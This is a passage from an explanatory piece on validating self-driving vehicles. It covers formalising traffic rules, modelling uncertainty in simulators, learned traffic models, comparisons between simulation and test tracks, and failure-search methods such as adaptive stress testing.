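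For example, they have to add an exception and a formula to the German rule on following distance, which requires drivers to leave enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Under a literal reading, the truck breaks this rule the moment the car cuts in, even though the truck did nothing wrong. A workable version might be: "always, if a vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not cut in during the last three seconds, the gap is at least the safe distance". The three seconds are a judgment about what is reasonable, and the safe distance needs a formula much like the RSS one, with the same parameters. A specification based on the law therefore still leaves room for argument about the parameters, although court decisions may help to settle it.

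*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) expresses rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic and evaluates them on a public dataset. Linear temporal logic can express that one event follows another, but it is unsuited to rules about how long something lasts. Researchers write such rules in STL or the closely related *metric temporal logic*.

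Some legal terms have no agreed threshold. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describe a joint project in which researchers, a carmaker, a law firm and a software company formalised 111 German rules for highway driving. To handle such terms, the team wrote each rule in two versions. One is true only when the vehicle has definitely complied, and the other only when it has definitely broken the rule. If everyone agrees that at a certain speed a following distance of 35 metres is enough and 10 metres is too little, a distance of 20 metres satisfies neither version. Engineers searching for failures can use the second version to avoid spending time on disputed cases, but a claim that the vehicle obeys the law should be based on the first.

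This takes a lot of expert time, and recent work tries to automate it. *TR2MTL* (2024) uses a large language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites it along with a system by Cai and colleagues (2024), in which a language model retrieves the relevant regulations when deciding how to drive. A translation can be a valid formula and still mean the wrong thing, as the two versions of "until" show, so somebody has to check it. One easy check is to run the formula on recorded traffic. If most drivers violate it, the formula is probably wrong, though sometimes most drivers do break the law. For example, five other drivers passed the Austin school bus in January, and a rule learned from them would have permitted what the Waymo car did.

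### When rules conflict

Suppose a car is too close to an obstacle in its lane to stop in time. It can stay in the lane and crash, or swerve across a double solid line into an empty lane. Almost everyone would want it to swerve, but if the specification is "never collide and never cross a solid line", both choices violate it.

Robustness can even rank a crash above a swerve across the line. Suppose the first rule requires more than 0.5 metres of clearance. A car that hits the obstacle has zero clearance, so its robustness is −0.5. If the swerving car crosses the line by 1.2 metres, its robustness is −1.2, which is worse. An engineer could rescale the two rules to correct the ranking here, but the same scaling might give the wrong ranking in another case.

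*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposed ranking the rules. Its authors worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and used the method on its cars. In a *rulebook*, each rule is a function that assigns every trajectory a violation score, with zero for full compliance. The score can reflect how serious the violation is, such as the time spent above the speed limit or the kinetic energy transferred to people in a crash. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. If "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross a solid line", swerving across the line to avoid a collision is better than colliding, however far the car crosses. Developers can leave rules unranked where the order doesn't matter.

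A rulebook is more useful to a planner than to a tester because it ranks trajectories, while a tester needs a specification that passes or fails each one. A tester could write "never cross a solid line unless staying in the lane would cause a collision", but if the car crossed the line, the recorded trajectory doesn't show whether staying in the lane would have caused one. The tester has to rerun the scene in simulation with the car staying in its lane, and the result then depends on how well the simulator predicts the other road users.

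### Blame and harm

Ranking becomes controversial when every option involves a crash. Censi and colleagues tested such a case on their planner. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed 12.9 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down before the impact. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed than in the first crash.

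Censi and colleagues think national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate. They put human safety at the top but regard the order of the other main groups of rules as open to discussion.

Blame also affects testing. A search of simulated traffic can turn up many collisions that the vehicle could not have prevented, such as being rammed from behind at a red light. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), a Stanford study, uses some of the RSS rules to determine who was responsible for each collision. This helps engineers concentrate on failures they can fix, but it can also hide some. If the truck could brake at 5 metres per second squared after a one-second delay, its RSS distance behind the slower car would be about 65 metres, so a driver who cut in at 20 metres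 would clearly be reckless. A specification that counted only collisions the truck caused would ignore the resulting crash, even if the truck could have avoided it by braking. The fifth RSS rule, on avoiding crashes that others cause, covers this collision. A failure rate that excludes collisions the vehicle didn't cause also can't be compared with Waymo's crash rates, which count crashes regardless of fault.

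### What the specification leaves out

A vehicle can meet a specification in ways that its writers never intended. A parked car satisfies most safety rules, so engineers need to add a requirement such as "eventually reach the destination". The school-bus formula above only requires a car that has stopped to stay stopped, so a car that never stops for the bus also satisfies it.

More serious omissions come from situations that nobody considered. Koopman and colleagues list several that fall outside the RSS following rule, including one in which the car in front swerves to reveal a much slower vehicle. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 29.35 metres behind the leader, when the leader swerves around a broken-down car 40 metres ahead of the follower. Even if the follower doesn't accelerate during its response time, it needs 50 metres to stop at its assumed braking rate. It therefore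 hits the broken-down car, even though it kept the RSS safe distance from the leader throughout.

The number of rules needed is hard to estimate. Censi and colleagues had about 15 in their production software, which covered a limited operating area. They estimated that covering the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. The German project needed 111 for highway driving alone, so 200 may be too few, though the two teams may have counted rules differently.

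A search can only find violations of written rules, but the Stanford AI Lab post points out that testing can reveal missing requirements as well as bugs. To find missing requirements, engineers have to look at runs that passed, particularly unusual ones, and ask whether they would accept that behaviour on a real road.

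## How is the simulated world built, and how far can it be trusted?

To check a specification in simulation, engineers need a simulated world that produces realistic trajectories. To estimate how often the vehicle fails, they also need each trajectory to turn up about as often as it would on the road. The nominal distribution p sets those frequencies. Engineers usually assemble it from four parts: the starting scene, the behaviour of other road users, the sensor errors, and the dynamics, meaning how vehicles respond to steering, throttle and brakes. Multiplying the parts gives the probability of a whole trajectory:

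p(τ) = p(s₁) × ∏ₜ p(oₜ | sₜ) · p(uₜ | s₁, …, sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, uₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the scene at time t, oₜ is the observation from the vehicle's sensors, uₜ is what the other road users do, and aₜ is the vehicle's own action. The formula has no term for the probability of aₜ because the driving software calculates aₜ from the observations.

In the truck example, only the sensor errors were random. A realistic model also needs distributions for where the car cuts in, what its driver does next and how well the truck's brakes work.

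### Fitting the parts to data

Each part has parameters, such as the standard deviation σ of the sensor errors, which engineers estimate from recordings. *Maximum likelihood* picks the values that make the recorded data most probable. For n errors e₁, …, eₙ from a bell curve with mean zero, it gives σ² = (e₁² + … + eₙ²)/n. For n waiting times from an exponential distribution, it gives a rate of n divided by their sum.

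*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) fits exponential rates to recordings of human drivers. It divides driving into eight states, depending on whether the car was at an intersection, travelling faster than 15 metres per second, and braking. Fast drivers between intersections started to brake 2,870 times, at a fitted rate of 171 per hour. The same change happened only twice inside intersections, at a fitted rate of 1,800 per hour. Maximum likelihood gives a single number in both cases, although there is almost no data for the second.

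*Bayesian inference* keeps track of the difference. It starts with a *prior*, a distribution over the values that seem plausible before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get a *posterior*:

p(λ | data) ∝ p(data | λ) · p(λ)

With a prior that gives equal weight to every order of magnitude, the 95% interval is 164 to 177 per hour for the first rate and about 220 to 5,000 per hour for the second.

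The two methods also differ on events that never appear in the recordings. Maximum likelihood gives them a rate of zero, so the simulator can never produce them. This is correct when an event is impossible, and Popov and colleagues point out that a car driving slowly and braking can't go straight to driving fast. But if an event is merely rare, a suitable prior keeps its rate above zero.

Engineers carry uncertainty about the parameters into the safety estimate by drawing a set of parameters from the posterior, simulating with it, and repeating with new sets. The result is the failure probability averaged over the posterior.

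### Small errors in the tail

Suppose a truck hits the car only if a single sensor error exceeds 25 metres. If σ is 5 metres, the error must exceed five standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If σ is really 5.5 metres, the same error is 4.5 standard deviations out, and the probability is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Raising σ by 10% makes the collision about ten times as likely.

About 200 independent readings are enough to estimate σ to within 10%. But to estimate the failure probability to within 20%, engineers would need to know σ to within about 0.7%, which takes nearly 40,000 readings.

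With little data, the posterior average can be far above the figure that maximum likelihood gives. In the table, the estimate of σ is 5 metres in every row, and the prior again gives equal weight to every order of magnitude:

| Readings used to estimate σ | Average probability of an error above 25 m |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| σ known exactly | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

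With 20 readings, the average is about 120 times the figure for a known σ. Most of that comes from the small chance that σ is much larger than 5 metres.

All these figures still assume that the errors follow a bell curve. Suppose one reading in 10,000 comes from a different process, such as the tracker locking on to the wrong vehicle, and these readings have a standard deviation of 15 metres. The overall standard deviation rises by only 0.04%, too little to notice, but errors above 25 metres become about 18 times as common. A sample of 40,000 readings would contain about four of these bad ones, and an engineer might well discard them as outliers.

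### Randomness and ignorance

The posterior average combines two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is randomness in the world, so engineers couldn't predict the next error even if they knew σ exactly. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance about the world, such as not knowing σ, and is the only one of the two that more data reduces.

The distinction matters for a fleet. Suppose engineers are sure that each truck has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the car at each cut-in. Over 100 million cut-ins, they should expect about 100 collisions. Suppose instead that there is a 99% chance that the sensors are practically perfect and a 1% chance that every truck has a collision probability of one in 10,000 at each cut-in. The average probability is still one in a million, but the fleet will have either almost no collisions or about 10,000, because every truck would share the problem, as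 with the school-bus fault.

A range is therefore worth reporting alongside the average. If engineers know only that σ lies between 4.5 and 5.5 metres, the probability of an error above 25 metres lies between 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Plotting this range for every threshold gives a *probability box*, which is wider when engineers know less about σ and has a slope that shows how much the error varies at random.

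### Who drives the other cars?

Other road users are probably the hardest part to model, because they react to the vehicle under test. The simplest method is to replay recorded traffic, but the replayed cars can't respond if new driving software does something different, as Waymo's *Sim Agents* page explains. If the truck brakes earlier than the recorded vehicle did, the replayed car behind may drive into it, and the simulator then records a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

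Rule-based models do react. The best known is the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), which sets a driver's acceleration from the speed v, the gap s to the car in front and the closing speed Δv:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The driver wants to travel at v₀ and keep a gap of s*, which consists of a standstill distance s₀, a time gap T, and extra room when closing on the car in front. The other parameters are the maximum acceleration a and a comfortable braking rate b. On an empty road the last term vanishes, and the driver speeds up until v reaches v₀.

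IDM has few parameters, each with a clear meaning, and it works well for steady following. It does worse in a cut-in. For example, an IDM driver in the truck's place might be travelling at 25 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car doing 19. With v₀ = 30, T = 1.5, s₀ = 2, a = 1 and b = 2, the desired gap is 92.5 metres, so the formula gives a braking rate of 21 metres per second squared, roughly twice what tyres can manage on a dry road. Real drivers often accept a short gap for a few seconds while it opens up.

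An IDM driver is also never distracted. If engineers use IDM to simulate the traffic behind an autonomous vehicle, they will probably see too few rear-end collisions, which are a common kind of crash in Waymo's record.

Scenario languages give the engineer more control over what happens. In the language Scenic, a short program defines a probability distribution over scenes. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses Scenic to describe a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses hesitantly. The pedestrian starts 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres, pauses for 1 to 3 seconds, then carries on. Each value has a uniform distribution over its range.

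These ranges are useful for finding failures, but they don't describe how pedestrians usually behave. About 2% of the simulated crossings broke the safety rule. That figure is not a failure probability for real streets, because nobody fitted the distributions to real pedestrians.

### Traffic models learned from data

Learned simulators imitate recorded traffic instead of following hand-written rules. Many work like a language model, but they predict the next short piece of each road user's motion instead of the next word. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) introduced the standard benchmark for these simulators. Waymo is holding no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain active, according to its *Challenges* page.

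In the benchmark, a model receives one second of recorded traffic and a map, then generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. For each road user, the scoring program builds histograms of features such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object and whether a collision occurred. It then calculates how probable the real future was under those histograms. The realism score is a weighted average over the features, and higher is better.

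*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) has a table of results that runs from a model in which everyone keeps a constant velocity up to the real recordings. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score for SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator, and *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a learned system.

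| Traffic model | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.399 |
| SUMO (2024 version of the benchmark) | 0.653 |
| CNeVA, a learned model whose drivers engineers can adjust | 0.715 |
| SMART-R1, a learned model | 0.786 |
| RLFTSim, a learned model | 0.787 |
| The recorded future itself | 0.833 |

The recordings score below 1 because the histograms pool all eight seconds, so even a perfect copy spreads its probability over several values. The 0.833 figure comes from a 2024 paper and is only a rough ceiling. RLFTSim's tiny lead over SMART-R1 probably means nothing, since Ahmadi and colleagues rescored older entries under slightly different assumptions.

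RLFTSim uses reinforcement learning to improve an imitation model called SMART. It generates several futures for a scene, removes each in turn, and rewards those whose removal lowers the realism score most. This raised the score on the test set from 0.782 to 0.787. The gain is harder to interpret because RLFTSim trains directly on the benchmark's measure. Ahmadi and colleagues caution that scores may be levelling off because the measure is inadequate, rather than because simulators are nearly perfect.

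Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* gives good reasons to share that doubt. Collisions and driving off the road carry half the weight in the score. In a sample of 5,000 scenes from Waymo's training data, 4.2% of the trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% went off the road. She attributes almost all of the collisions to labelling errors, since the dataset records ordinary driving. An imaginary driver who never collided or left the road, but matched the recorded humans in every other way, would score only 0.72.

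*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) found a similar conflict with real models. A version of SMART scored 0.755, compared with 0.725 for drivers trained mainly against copies of themselves, but SMART's drivers collided more often.

The score's main limitation for safety testing is that it averages over ordinary traffic. If real drivers make reckless cut-ins once in a million scenes and a model produced them a hundred times too rarely, the score would hardly change, but an estimate of the failure probability could be badly wrong. SUMO scores lower but needs less compute and is easier to interpret, so an engineer can at least see which behaviours its rules leave out.

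Some learned models let engineers adjust how simulated drivers behave. CNeVA, for example, has separate controls for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. Lu and colleagues report that when they adjusted an early version to favour lower speeds, 76% of the cars stalled. The final version kept 95% of the recorded speed, but its cars left the road more often than the recorded ones. Making drivers more aggressive also changes the nominal distribution, so engineers have to correct for this when they estimate failure probabilities.

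### How do engineers check a simulator?

In *Validation*, Roy and Oberkampf (2012) define model validation as quantitatively assessing a model against experimental observations. The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* adds that the model's prediction should be within a tolerance that depends on the model's intended use. For example, a simulator accurate enough to expose a braking bug may be far too crude to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁷.

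Engineers usually first check the model against recordings they held back when fitting it. They should hold back whole trips or whole streets, because consecutive seconds of one drive are nearly identical. They should also check the extremes separately. Among 10,000 held-back sensor errors, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres predicts about 27 larger than 15 metres in either direction, but fewer than one larger than 20 metres. Ten errors above 20 metres would be strong evidence against the bell curve, even if it fitted the middle of the histogram perfectly.

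Engineers need to check the timing of errors separately, because a histogram pooled over time can't distinguish independent errors from a single error that persists through a cut-in. The persistent error is far more dangerous for the truck. Cornelisse notes that the realism benchmark has a similar weakness because it ignores when events happen in a run. To detect persistent errors, engineers can measure how strongly each error correlates with the next.

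Engineers run the same test in simulation and on a track to see whether the vehicle behaves the same way in both, because comparing the simulator with recordings doesn't show this.

### Do simulated failures happen on a track?

Fremont and colleagues tested their hesitant pedestrian scenario in simulation and at a real test site in California. They built a detailed 3D copy of the site from lidar scans and photographs, then ran 1,294 simulated crossings with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. A run failed if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. They chose two failures, three near-failures and two clearly safe cases, and repeated them with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

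| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 8 | 5 |
| Near-failure | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight runs that repeated a simulated failure (62.5%) were unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. The 95% interval is roughly 24 to 91%, and even that is calculated as if repeats of the same two cases were independent. The study shows that simulation can find real failures, but it can't establish what fraction of simulated failures are real, even for this one car and crossing.

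The runs that passed in simulation matter more for a safety claim. Let q be the fraction of cases that fail in simulation, r the chance that such a failure recurs on the track, and m the chance that a case which passed in simulation fails on the track. The real failure rate is then

q·r + (1 − q)·m.

With q = 0.02, r = 5/8 and m = 1/15, the real failure rate is about 8%, and more than four-fifths of the failures come from cases that passed in simulation. The true value of m was probably much lower, since the researchers deliberately chose near-failures. But the five clearly safe runs were too few to show that m was negligible, because zero failures in five runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, also reason formally about how well synthetic and real outcomes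 agree, and they describe their example as only a first step.

Fremont and colleagues also measured how much the simulation differed from the track tests. In one near-failure case, the car never came closer than 5.85 metres in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in a track run. Some of the difference arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The researchers therefore simulated four track runs again using the actual timings. At the worst moment, the simulated and real paths still differed by about 5 to 11 units on a measure that counts one second of delay the same as one metre of distance. They concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

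They suggest several causes. The simulated lidar produced fewer points than the real one, and the simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope accurately. Apollo also ran on different hardware, which changed its timing. Even identical simulations differed by about 1 to 4 on the same measure. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. For software like this, the formula for p(τ) does need a term for the vehicle's own action.

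This test covered one low-speed manoeuvre with software from January 2019, and newer simulators may match reality better. Paired tests are still slow to run. About eight people needed half a day to set this one up and another half a day to complete around 25 runs.

### Conditions absent from the data

Held-back recordings usually come from the same roads and seasons as those used for fitting, so they can't show how a model performs elsewhere. The recordings Popov and colleagues used only include speeds up to 80 km/h, while the truck in the example travels at 90 km/h. Waymo's benchmark leaves out anything that enters the scene after the simulation begins, and none of its features records whether drivers stop for a school bus. A Bayesian posterior doesn't solve this, because it covers uncertainty about the model's parameters but not about what the model omits.

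Engineers can estimate how often they will meet a type of event they haven't recorded before. Suppose they sort a million recorded cut-ins into types, and 50 of the types occur exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* divides 50 by a million, which gives a 5 in 100,000 chance that the next cut-in is of a new type. The result depends on how finely they divide the types. It also assumes that the next cut-in comes from the same roads and traffic as the recorded ones, which would not be true in a new city or a first winter.

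Engineers can't use the estimate to predict how the vehicle will behave in an unfamiliar cut-in. They can narrow the operational design domain to exclude conditions they know are missing, or have the vehicle check for unfamiliar inputs as it drives. Otherwise they have to allow for every unfamiliar cut-in ending in a collision. Then, if the simulator gives a failure probability of 7 in 10 million for the familiar types, the upper bound for all cut-ins is about 5 in 100,000, roughly 70 times as high.

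## How are failures found without simulating at random?

If a simulated run drawn at random from the nominal distribution fails with probability P_fail, engineers need an average of 1/P_fail runs to see one failure. For the truck and the car that cuts in, this is about 1.3 million runs, and a 95% chance of at least one collision requires about 4 million. If a run in a detailed simulator takes a minute, 1.3 million runs take two and a half years on one computer, and engineers have to start again when the software changes.

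Random simulation is slow because each run is chosen without using the results of earlier runs. If the truck misses two readings and stops 2 metres short of the car, a small change to that run might produce a collision, but the next run is still chosen at random. Search methods use earlier results to choose the next run.

### Falsification as minimisation

Most search methods need a score for each run, and robustness provides one. If f is the simulator, which turns a list of disturbances x into a trajectory, falsification becomes an optimisation problem:

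minimise ρ(f(x)) over x, and stop as soon as the result is below zero.

For the truck, robustness is the smallest gap, which changes only in steps. The gap is 14 metres if the truck brakes at the first reading, 8 if it misses one reading, 2 if it misses two, and negative if it misses all three.

A crude way to find a collision is to ignore the bell curve and draw each error uniformly between −20 and 20 metres. About 0.6% of combinations end in a collision, so engineers need about 160 runs instead of 1.3 million. But the collision they find will probably be implausible. One with errors of 12.5, 15.5 and 18.5 metres, in the middle of the failing ranges, is over 400 times less likely than the most likely failure. Robustness doesn't help engineers choose between collisions, because the truck misses the same three readings in all of them.

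The problem is worse in traffic. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that an oncoming car can always swerve into the vehicle's lane at the last moment, so a search that ignores likelihood can nearly always find a collision that no software could have avoided.

Adding likelihood to the score steers the search toward likely failures. In one version that Corso and colleagues describe, a run's score is its robustness if it meets the specification and −p(τ) if it fails, where p(τ) is the run's likelihood. Any failure then scores lower than any safe run, and the most likely failure scores lowest. A simpler version subtracts λp(τ) from the robustness of every run, where engineers choose the weight λ. If λ is too large, the lowest score goes to an ordinary run without a failure.

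### Searching over whole runs

An *evolutionary algorithm* starts with a population of random disturbance lists. It simulates them all and favours those with the lowest robustness. It then makes new lists by joining the start of one survivor to the end of another and by changing a few numbers at random. A list with a first error of 7 metres has a robustness of 8 instead of 14, so it will probably survive. Its descendants can keep that first error while varying the later ones.

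The algorithm needs only a score for each run from the simulator, but it isn't guaranteed to find a failure. It also stalls when all scores are equal, because selection is then no better than chance. For example, if every first error in the population is below 5 metres, every list scores 14.

One variant evolves short temporal-logic formulas, called *failure descriptions*, instead of lists of numbers. For the truck, a good one would be "every error in the first three seconds exceeds 17 metres", since every run that satisfies it ends in a collision. This gives engineers a pattern, which is usually more helpful than a single example.

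*Bayesian optimisation* suits simulators that are too slow to run many times. It fits a statistical model to the results so far. For any untried list of disturbances, the model gives a predicted robustness μ and an uncertainty σ. A common rule is to simulate the list with the lowest value of μ − κσ, where κ sets the weight given to uncertainty. Suppose κ is 2, and the model predicts 3 metres for one list, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and 5 metres for another, with an uncertainty of 3. Their scores are 2 and −1, so the algorithm simulates the second list. Its predicted robustness is higher, but its actual robustness is much more likely to be negative.

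Bayesian optimisation can also handle simulators that give slightly different results each time. However, its usual model, a Gaussian process, works poorly with many disturbances or many past runs. Some researchers therefore fit one model to the whole space and separate models to promising regions.

Both methods treat a run as one long list, which makes long runs hard to search.

### Growing a tree of states

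If the simulator reveals its state, a search can build runs one step at a time and reuse the useful parts. A *rapidly-exploring random tree* (RRT), a method from robot path planning, begins with the starting state and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random target state, such as a gap of 1 metre with the truck closing at 6 metres per second.
2. Find the state in the tree that is nearest to the target.
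3. Choose a disturbance that should move the simulation from that state towards the target, for example by trying several at random.
4. Simulate one step and add the new state to the tree.

The search succeeds when a branch reaches a failure.

The second step often causes trouble because the state nearest the target may be a poor one to grow the tree from. Suppose the tree contains one state in which the gap is 8 metres and the truck is closing at 6 metres per second without braking, and another in which the gap is 4 metres and the truck is closing at 4 metres per second and braking. The braking state is nearer to the target by ordinary distance, but in this example no sensor error can make the truck stop braking, so growing the tree from that state wastes time. Engineers can replace distance with an estimate of the time needed to reach the target, or penalise states from which the tree repeatedly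 fails to reach new states.

An RRT also has to be able to return to any state in the tree, either by loading it or by replaying the disturbances that led to it. Long runs may need very large trees. Corso and colleagues describe a variant that starts from a collision and works backwards. It was better at finding rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system, but it needs a simulator that can start from any state.

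### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) builds simulation runs step by step and aims to find the most likely failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues treat the search as a *Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. In AST, the state is that of the simulator, which contains the system under test. The agent controls the environment by choosing the next disturbance, and the simulator then calculates the next state.

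The reward at each step is:

- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how close it came
- ln p(xₜ | sₜ) otherwise, the logarithm of the disturbance's likelihood in the current state

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward rises with the likelihood of the whole run. The value of R_E sets the balance between finding a failure and keeping the run plausible. In the truck example, with log-likelihood measured relative to a run without errors, the totals are:

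| Run | Miss distance | Log-likelihood | Total if R_E = 0 | Total if R_E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 14 m | 0 | −14 | −14 |
| Truck just misses one reading | 8 m | −0.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| Truck just misses two | 2 m | −2.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Truck just misses all three | Collision | −8.7 | −8.7 | 91.3 |
| Three errors of 20 m | Collision | −24 | −24 | 76 |

With R_E at zero, a near miss has the highest total, because the likelihood penalty for the third error is larger than the agent's gain from causing a collision. With R_E at 100, both collisions score higher than every safe run, and the more likely collision scores highest. Once R_E is large enough, raising it further does not change the ranking.

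The most likely failure depends on the nominal distribution. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent between steps. If the truck's sensors instead repeat the same error every second, the most likely failure is a constant error just above 17 metres, which points to a different fault.

To choose the disturbances, Lee and colleagues use *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each iteration simulates one run from start to finish. At each point already in the tree, the algorithm picks the disturbance with the highest value of

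Q + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the average total reward from that point on after choosing the disturbance, n is how often the algorithm has tried it, N is the number of visits to the point, and c is a constant. The second term favours disturbances that the algorithm has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, the algorithm adds a new branch, finishes the run with random disturbances, and updates Q along the path.

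Since there are infinitely many possible disturbances, the algorithm also has to limit how many it tries at each point. It adds a new one only while the number already tried is below kN^α, where N is the number of visits to that point. With the values used in the aircraft study described below, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the algorithm tries about 25 disturbances at a point it has visited 100 times.

Tree search can greatly reduce the number of simulations needed. In the truck example, a search that always continued from the furthest point reached would need about 6 random draws to get past the first reading, 72 for the second and 3,000 for the third, or roughly 3,000 in total, compared with 1.3 million complete runs. A real tree search would need more draws because it also explores other branches.

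### When the simulator hides its state

Testers can't read the internal state of many simulators. Lee and colleagues tested aircraft software that came as a compiled program with a hidden memory, so they controlled the simulator's random numbers instead. A computer generates these from a starting value called a *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same numbers.

The agent's action is then a seed instead of a disturbance. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from the nominal distribution and moves forward one step. It returns the likelihood of that step, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. The search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there, so it does not need access to the simulator's state.

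This makes AST easy to connect to large simulators, but the search can't make small adjustments to a disturbance, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated numbers. Replay also fails if the simulation has any randomness that the seeds don't control. In the test-track study by Fremont and colleagues, identical simulations of the Apollo driving software produced different paths, so a saved list of seeds might not reproduce a failure.

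### Near mid-air collisions

Lee and colleagues used AST on prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system. A failure was a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The 100 two-aircraft encounters came from a statistical model of US air traffic, with starting positions likely to bring the aircraft close together. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres. Sensors had no errors, and pilots obeyed the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. Each search ran for 2,000 iterations of up to 50 steps.

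The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. Because the search chose manoeuvres to cause one, 18% is not a failure rate. In a separate set of almost six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters, roughly 20% less often than the system it was designed to replace.

The researchers sorted the failures by hand to look for patterns. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot responded to the first advisory, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred against the advisory and then complied, which pilots don't normally do. The simulated pilots kept flying their intended path during the delay before they responded, regardless of the advisory, so these failures partly reflect a weakness in the nominal distribution.

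Lee and colleagues also describe *differential* stress testing, which runs two simulators side by side with the same seeds and rewards the agent when the system under test fails and an older system does not. They used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, but a robotaxi company could compare two software releases the same way. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared in a new release, so such a search might have found it if the simulator included school buses and the specification covered them.

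### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied AST to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The car used a modified Intelligent Driver Model that treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to follow. At each step the search controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and velocity.

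The study compared tree search with *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network takes the current state and outputs a distribution over the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, training adjusts the network so that disturbances that led to high rewards become more likely. Ending in a collision carried no penalty, while a run without one lost at least 10,000 points. Unusual disturbances also lost points, so a total closer to zero means a more plausible collision.

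| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps per run | Deep learning: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One pedestrian, near the road | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| 2. One pedestrian, further back | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| 3. Two pedestrians | 16 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more plausible than those found by tree search in all three scenarios. Part of the difference came from small sensor errors that tree search failed to remove, but deep reinforcement learning still scored better when the researchers set those errors to zero.

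The evidence on speed is weaker. Koren and colleagues say that deep learning needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search, but by their own figures it needed 43% as many in scenario 2. They also multiplied the average for tree search by 100 to account for the repeats needed for confidence in the result. The table leaves out that factor, and without it tree search used far fewer steps than deep learning in scenario 2. The two counts also measure different things, because the tree search count stops at the first collision.

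Scenario 2 revealed a fault in the car's design. The pedestrian walked on at a normal pace, and the car hit them because it ignored anyone who hadn't yet stepped into the road. Random simulation would probably have found this quickly too, since hardly anything unusual had to happen. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* later tried to solve this problem with rules about responsibility. The simulated pedestrians also took no notice of the car, so "likely" here means likely for a pedestrian who isn't looking.

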